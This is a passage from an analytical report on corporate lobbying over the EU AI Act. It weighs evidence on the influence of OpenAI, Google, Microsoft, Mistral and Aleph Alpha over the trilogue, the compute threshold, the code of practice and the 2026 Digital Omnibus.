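| No threshold based on computing power | Google | Refused |
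| No disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google and Microsoft | Refused |
| No labelling of generated text | Google and Microsoft | Refused |

The removal of outside experts is the companies' most important success, but the US government also sought it, suggesting in August 2023 that experts "need only be 'sufficiently' independent". OpenAI benefited too, but these papers are evidence only of other companies' lobbying.

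### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) argues that two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, "tipped the scales". Mistral's chief lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had called for more regulation while in office. In 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would damage their competitiveness. Mistral's representatives also dined with President Emmanuel Macron. Another guest, Stanislas Polu of the start-up Dust, later wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state's highest authority make an announcement based on it the next.

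In Germany, Aleph Alpha's founder Jonas Andrulis attended a cabinet retreat in August 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company insisted on regulating applications rather than models. After officials from the three countries met industry representatives in October, the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation". In *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Vranken interpreted Habeck's emphasis on the risk-based approach as an industry talking point.

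The evidence of access is strong and the timing fits. Negotiators' accounts also support a link between the companies and their governments, since France and Germany argued openly that firms like Mistral would suffer. But Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all argued for regulating applications, and the Commission had built its 2021 proposal on the same argument. A government that wanted a national AI industry might have reached the same position even if the dinner at the Élysée had not taken place.

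Both start-ups were satisfied with the result. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis credited "significant improvements on the finish line". The companies had avoided most safety duties, although their governments had failed to keep the second tier out of the Act.

American companies may have gained from this campaign without leading it. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who reported that participants saw Big Tech's lobbying fade towards the end because Mistral was doing its "dirty work". In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Green members of Parliament then asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The later investment makes their suspicion understandable but doesn't show that the companies coordinated in 2023.

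*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis from Peking University, also credits the European start-ups. It uses process tracing, which reconstructs a decision step by step to test rival causes. Wang argues that small domestic firms had better access to their governments, more credible information and values closer to the EU's own. Wang describes legislators who withstood Big Tech until June 2023, while the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory believes that lobbying had already persuaded Parliament to drop high-risk status. The thesis draws partly on press reports and company papers, so its agreement about the autumn is not fully independent confirmation.

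Wang also cites a peer-reviewed process-tracing study by Francesca Palmiotto, published in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* in 2025. Palmiotto followed the protection of fundamental rights through the drafts and found that the institutions had different priorities and that the final law protected rights less well than expected. The study is about rights and does not establish which company had the most influence.

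Bargaining between the institutions, rather than lobbying, explains part of the result. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the adopted rules to the substance of Parliament's text, the structure of the Council's, and the EU's existing laws on digital services and markets. Tudorache told IAPP that the dispute over models was "interlinked" with disputes over police use of biometric identification and over enforcement, and that negotiators had to solve all three in parallel. Parliament may have made concessions on models to win concessions elsewhere. Tudorache also spoke of "strong forces at play", but IAPP's account of the interviews names Mistral and not OpenAI.

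### OpenAI's ideas on frontier models

OpenAI publicly favoured special rules for the most capable models. In July 2023 it published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which its staff had written with Markus Anderljung and other outside researchers. They proposed safety standards, registration with regulators, outside scrutiny of models and possibly licences. An appendix on defining such models used 10^26 training operations as an example threshold. In its position paper *AI Act Trilogue*, RCG asked the negotiators for a "frontier" tier defined by computing power and referred readers to that appendix.

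OpenAI's ideas could therefore plausibly have influenced the systemic-risk tier, but the match is loose. The adopted law requires neither licences nor outside scrutiny, and its threshold is ten times lower. The presidency's draft of 28 November did use 10^26, but so did President Biden's executive order on AI, issued four weeks earlier. *Frontier AI Regulation* was also a general policy proposal by authors from many organisations, not a request to amend the AI Act.

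### Who gained from the threshold

Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only system above the threshold. In answers published in December 2023, the Commission named GPT-4 and said Google's Gemini was probably a second. By either account, OpenAI was among the first companies to face the strictest duties.

The late change in the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations probably brought GPT-4 under the presumption based on computing power. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 operations. The higher threshold would have excluded GPT-4, although the presidency's separate test of 10,000 business users might have covered it. If OpenAI was trying to shape the threshold, it failed on this point.

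The adopted tier could still suit OpenAI. The threshold exempted its smaller models from safety duties, and GPT-4 faced no mandatory external audit of the kind under discussion in October. OpenAI could run its own evaluations and help write the code that would define good practice.

OpenAI's competitive position suggests the opposite. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, warned that imposing full duties on every provider would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By that reasoning, Article 28b would have burdened OpenAI's smaller rivals more heavily, and the tiered rules removed that advantage. OpenAI got lighter rules than the toughest proposals of 2023, but its European competitors got much lighter ones.

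### Models not yet on the market

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft asked member states to exempt foundation models that are not on the market, and the adopted definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. OpenAI's five requests in 2022 did not include this exemption. Before Microsoft's paper, the Council's 2022 position had already exempted research and development on AI systems, and Parliament's 2023 position had exempted most testing before release. On 28 November 2023 the presidency extended the exemption to models. By 6 December the negotiators had removed it from the definition and required providers in the systemic-risk tier to address risks from a model's "development". The adopted law contains both the exemption and the reference to development. This matters in the 2026 dispute over EU inquiries into OpenAI's test incidents,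 because a company can rely on the exemption for an unreleased model, while the Commission can answer that Article 55 extends to development. If the exemption benefits OpenAI now, that is only weak evidence that OpenAI sought it in 2023.

### Gaps in the record

Much of the documentation from the trilogues is public only because someone leaked it. IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online* reported that in January 2024 Bertuzzi published an 892-page document showing the agreed text beside the institutions' earlier positions. Even leaked drafts rarely show who asked for a change.

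Lobbying of the Council is especially hard to trace. The Swedish files contain what companies sent to one government, but the decisive resistance came from France, Germany and Italy. OpenAI could have made its case to those governments in conversations that left no public record. Members of Parliament, unlike the Commission, don't have to answer freedom of information requests about their meetings.

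The people who describe the talks also have interests in how others see them. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the start-ups' executives had investors to reassure. Tudorache and Benifei gave their interviews while still negotiating, when admitting weak points could have lost them votes in the Council.

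## Studies of lobbying across many companies, including on the code of practice

Most of the surviving documents from 2023 concern other companies, so they can't show how large a part OpenAI played in lobbying on the AI Act as a whole. Studies of many organisations give a rough idea, and they also cover lobbying in the years after the Act was adopted.

### Counting meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Members of the European Parliament declared 277 meetings on AI in 2023, up to 12 October. Parltrack, a project that tracks Parliament's work, collected the data for it. Companies and trade associations accounted for 185 of the meetings, or two-thirds, up from 56% between 2019 and 2022. Civil society groups accounted for about one in ten.

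| Meetings on AI in 2023 | Total | With industry | With OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Parliament, to 12 October | 277 | 185 (67%) | 7 (2.5%) |
| Members of Parliament, March only | 67 | Not given | 4 (6%) |
| Senior Commission officials | 97 | 84 (87%) | Not given |

OpenAI's seven meetings were 3.8% of the meetings with industry. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had by far the most, but Corporate Europe Observatory counts OpenAI as a newcomer among the top lobbyists. OpenAI was most active in March, when Parliament's lead negotiators were proposing high-risk status for complex generated text. It had four declared meetings that month. Google and Microsoft also had four each, and the American Chamber had seven.

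Some meetings are missing from these figures. Until autumn 2023, Parliament required only committee chairs and the members negotiating a particular law to publish their meetings. The count also includes only meetings whose descriptions contain "AI" or a similar phrase, so it would miss a conversation listed under "digital policy". If members left out every lobbyist's meetings at the same rate, adding the missing meetings would raise OpenAI's total but leave its share at 2.5%. If the only missing meetings were seven with OpenAI, its share would still be only about 5%.

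A bigger gap is that neither count in the table includes contacts with national governments. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Nobody has a comparable figure for OpenAI. The parliamentary count is also a poor measure of lobbying during the trilogue, since 225 of the 277 meetings took place before Parliament's vote in June.

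Of the 97 meetings that senior Commission officials held on AI, twelve were with civil society and one was with academics. Corporate Europe Observatory later put the corporate share for the whole of 2023 at 78%, compared with 87% in its earlier count. The difference may reflect meetings late in the year or a different way of classifying the organisations. Google had ten meetings with commissioners and their cabinets. OpenAI's known contacts at that level include its meeting with Vestager's cabinet and Altman's with von der Leyen. If both are in the data, they make up about 2% of the 97 meetings.

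Figures on lobbying budgets are even less informative about OpenAI. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the tech sector's spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023, mainly because the largest firms spent more. It gives no separate amount for OpenAI.

These numbers are good evidence that industry had much more access than its critics, and that OpenAI had a small part of that access. However, a courtesy call by a junior lobbyist counts the same as a visit by a chief executive. Microsoft is also counted separately, although its lobbying success could benefit OpenAI.

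### What businesses wanted from the law

Unequal access matters more if companies and other groups want different rules. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) tested whether they do, using responses to the Commission's 2020 public consultation, held a year before it proposed the Act. They excluded private citizens, unidentified respondents and organisations outside the EU, which reduced the 1,216 responses to 505. Businesses and business associations submitted 201 of these.

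Respondents had rated the importance of six possible requirements from 1 to 5. These covered training data quality, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety rules. The researchers averaged each respondent's ratings and used regression to estimate a typical score for each group. The estimates were 4.18 for businesses, 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for non-governmental organisations. Businesses also worried less about AI's risks, and the gap between them and other groups was wider in countries with stronger AI industries.

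Companies wanted laxer rules than everyone else but still rated mandatory requirements as important. In 2022, OpenAI took an ordinary position for a business by accepting regulation in principle and objecting to particular clauses. This makes it harder to credit OpenAI with outcomes that hundreds of other companies would also have welcomed.

The study does not name OpenAI. The company may have responded to the consultation, since the Commission's files on its exchanges with OpenAI include such feedback, but the main sample would have excluded an American company without a European office. The results hardly changed when Tallberg and colleagues added the non-EU organisations as a check. The questions also predate the debate over general-purpose models, and the study measures what organisations wanted, not whether they got it.

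### Why counting tactics does not measure influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines regulatory capture, which it defines as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and harms the public interest. The study draws on 17 interviews with policy experts, held in January and February 2024. Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13.

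The study is mainly about the United States. Only three interviews were with people from EU civil society, and the AI Act is mostly mentioned in passing. One EU researcher described industry attempts to widen the Act's open-source exemption and raise the computing threshold for advanced models. Negotiators lowered the threshold in the last weeks, so an attempt to raise it would have failed. The researcher mentioned OpenAI because it had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, which left governments with less information.

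Some of the evidence in Wei and colleagues comes from sources that other accounts of the AI Act also use, so it does not independently confirm those accounts. Wei and colleagues cite TIME's investigation of OpenAI as an example of companies that support regulation in public and resist it in private. One interviewee repeated Corporate Europe Observatory's figure for corporate meetings with the Commission, but gave it as 77% instead of 78%.

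In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues used news coverage instead. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, such as lobbying, private meetings, threats to withdraw investment and exaggerated claims about a technology. Two researchers read each of 100 news stories and recorded the mechanisms they found, 249 instances in all. The most common justification for companies' conduct, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the stories.

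Only 75 of the 100 stories appeared around the AI Act trilogues and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France, although the University of Edinburgh's press release, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, says that all 100 did. Those 75 came from the news agency Reuters. Researchers had shared the other 25 in a private forum, from a collection they had deliberately built around capture. Of the Reuters stories, 26 came from the period of the trilogues and the UK summit, and some of those may concern only Britain or the United States.

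How the researchers chose stories had a large effect on the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum stories but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Identifying a mechanism also took considerable judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 stories and had none in common for 35. The researchers included OpenAI in their definition of "Big AI" and used its name as one of the words for selecting headlines, but they published no breakdown of the results by company.

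Even a perfect count would not measure influence, because news coverage favours public and dramatic tactics, which aren't necessarily the effective ones. Altman's remark about leaving the EU was widely covered and would probably qualify as economic coercion, but it had no visible effect on Parliament. Microsoft's paper of 13 October 2023 went privately to member states, so a search of that month's news would have missed it, although the adopted law contains much of what Microsoft wanted.

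Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not address causal effects on regulation. In their study, "an instance of capture" means that a news story described a type of conduct that can lead to capture, although the phrase sounds like a case in which a company succeeded.

### Drafting the code of practice

The adopted Act left much of the detail on general-purpose models to the code of practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study, says the Act's provisions on these models are vague because they were added late in the legislative process. For example, the Act requires providers of models in the systemic-risk tier to assess and mitigate those risks, but companies need more detail on which risks to test for, how thoroughly, and what to do with the results.

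The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the code, and independent experts chaired the working groups that wrote it. More than 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. The office approved nearly 400, who commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025.

Participants did not have equal access to the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation with LobbyControl, found that model providers were invited to separate workshops with the chairs. OpenAI was reportedly invited, along with Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral. About 350 other organisations could attend only the general meetings, where they could submit questions in advance and vote on which ones they wanted answered, but could not speak freely or write comments. According to insiders, these organisations never received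 minutes of the provider workshops. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when they were told that only minor changes were still possible.

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true of the participant list, but Google overlooked the separate workshops.

Corporate Europe Observatory also questioned the role of three consultancies and research organisations that helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had worked with Microsoft and Google, and the think tank CEPS had several large technology companies as paying members. The three organisations arranged meetings and, according to insiders, summarised written comments for the drafters. The investigation does not show that they altered anything in their clients' favour.

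Its evidence on the text is stronger, because it compares lobbying papers with successive drafts:

| Subject | Request | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Google and Microsoft: make it an optional risk | Systemic risk that providers must assess | Optional risk |
| Datasets from third parties | Google and Microsoft: objected to the burden of proof | Copyright "due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain information |
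| Output that infringes copyright | No specific request quoted | Ban on infringing uses of the model | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk |

Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and said it would not sign without significant changes. Google and Microsoft used identical wording in their requests on discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory infers that the two companies coordinated, although both could have copied a trade association's text.

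Lobbying plausibly influenced the change on discrimination, since the companies made a specific request and the next draft granted it. The timing does not prove influence, because the Commission was by then promising "innovation-friendly" implementation and the chairs may have had their own reasons for shortening the list. The change is also weak evidence of OpenAI's own influence. The investigation places the company in the privileged group but attributes no request to it, and an invitation to a workshop does not show what its staff said there.

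### The case for industry input

Providers have information that the drafters needed, such as how long an evaluation takes, which safeguards fail and what records of training data they keep. Wei and colleagues worry about regulatory capture, but they also think some industry participation is desirable because it gives regulators technical expertise and a clearer view of the industry.

The code is voluntary, so it also depended on companies' consent. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that it would be "a joke" if providers refused to sign. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the AI Office gave providers direct access but also included civil society, which the Act had not required. Industry often helps write the technical rules for EU product laws, but *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the AI Act relies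 unusually heavily on self-regulation.

This is a good argument for consulting providers, and even for meeting them separately about confidential technical matters, but it doesn't explain why other participants could not see the minutes. It is also much weaker for discrimination than for testing methods, because whether a provider must look for large-scale discrimination is mostly a judgement about the public interest, on which engineers have no special authority.

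### The published code and OpenAI's signature

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security applies to those in the systemic-risk tier. The safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, though signatories must consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks. The final code dropped the duty to check third-party datasets for copyright problems.

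Companies did not get everything they wanted in the code of practice. Signatories in the systemic-risk tier must have independent outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is at least as safe as a comparable one or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. This rule partly restored a requirement that negotiators had dropped from the Act in 2023.

On 11 July, one day after the code of practice was published, OpenAI announced that it intended to sign it. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral also signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

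OpenAI's signature shows that the company found the code acceptable, but not that it shaped the text. Signing makes compliance simpler to show, so even a company that disliked parts of the code had a reason to sign.

The code's four risks are very similar to the four dangers that OpenAI tracked in the first version of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had warned that companies' voluntary policies "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation", and this may be an example. But other developers and outside researchers were working with similar lists. OpenAI also removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, three months before the code made harmful manipulation a compulsory subject of assessment, so if OpenAI wanted the code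 to follow its current policy, it did not fully succeed.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act itself as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. Industry had campaigned openly for a delay. In July 2025, more than 45 business leaders asked for a two-year "clock stop", according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025), and dozens of European start-ups had made a similar appeal days earlier.

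In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposal with the lobbying positions of large technology companies. A match would show that the companies got what they wanted, but not that their lobbying caused it. It would also be hard to attribute to any one company, because European start-ups, large industrial firms and the US government were all pressing for lighter rules at the same time.

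Parliament approved the amendment in June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment eases requirements for some types of business but also bans more AI practices. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it moves the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, makes it easier to process personal data to detect bias, and gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She considers the Act too demanding and thinks the EU has mainly given itself more time.

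OpenAI gained less from the delay than companies whose main products are high-risk systems. Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates, points out that the amendment did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. The duties that apply most directly to OpenAI therefore continued on schedule. OpenAI still benefits if it or its customers build high-risk applications, because they have longer to comply.

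The main changes do not grant the requests that legislators refused OpenAI in the adopted text. The Act still has no exception for updates that make a system safer, and its entries on education and employment are still not limited to systems that make or evaluate decisions. The 2026 change to Article 25 comes closest, but it only extended a concession that OpenAI largely had, because the 2024 version already did not require providers that ruled out high-risk uses to hand over documents.
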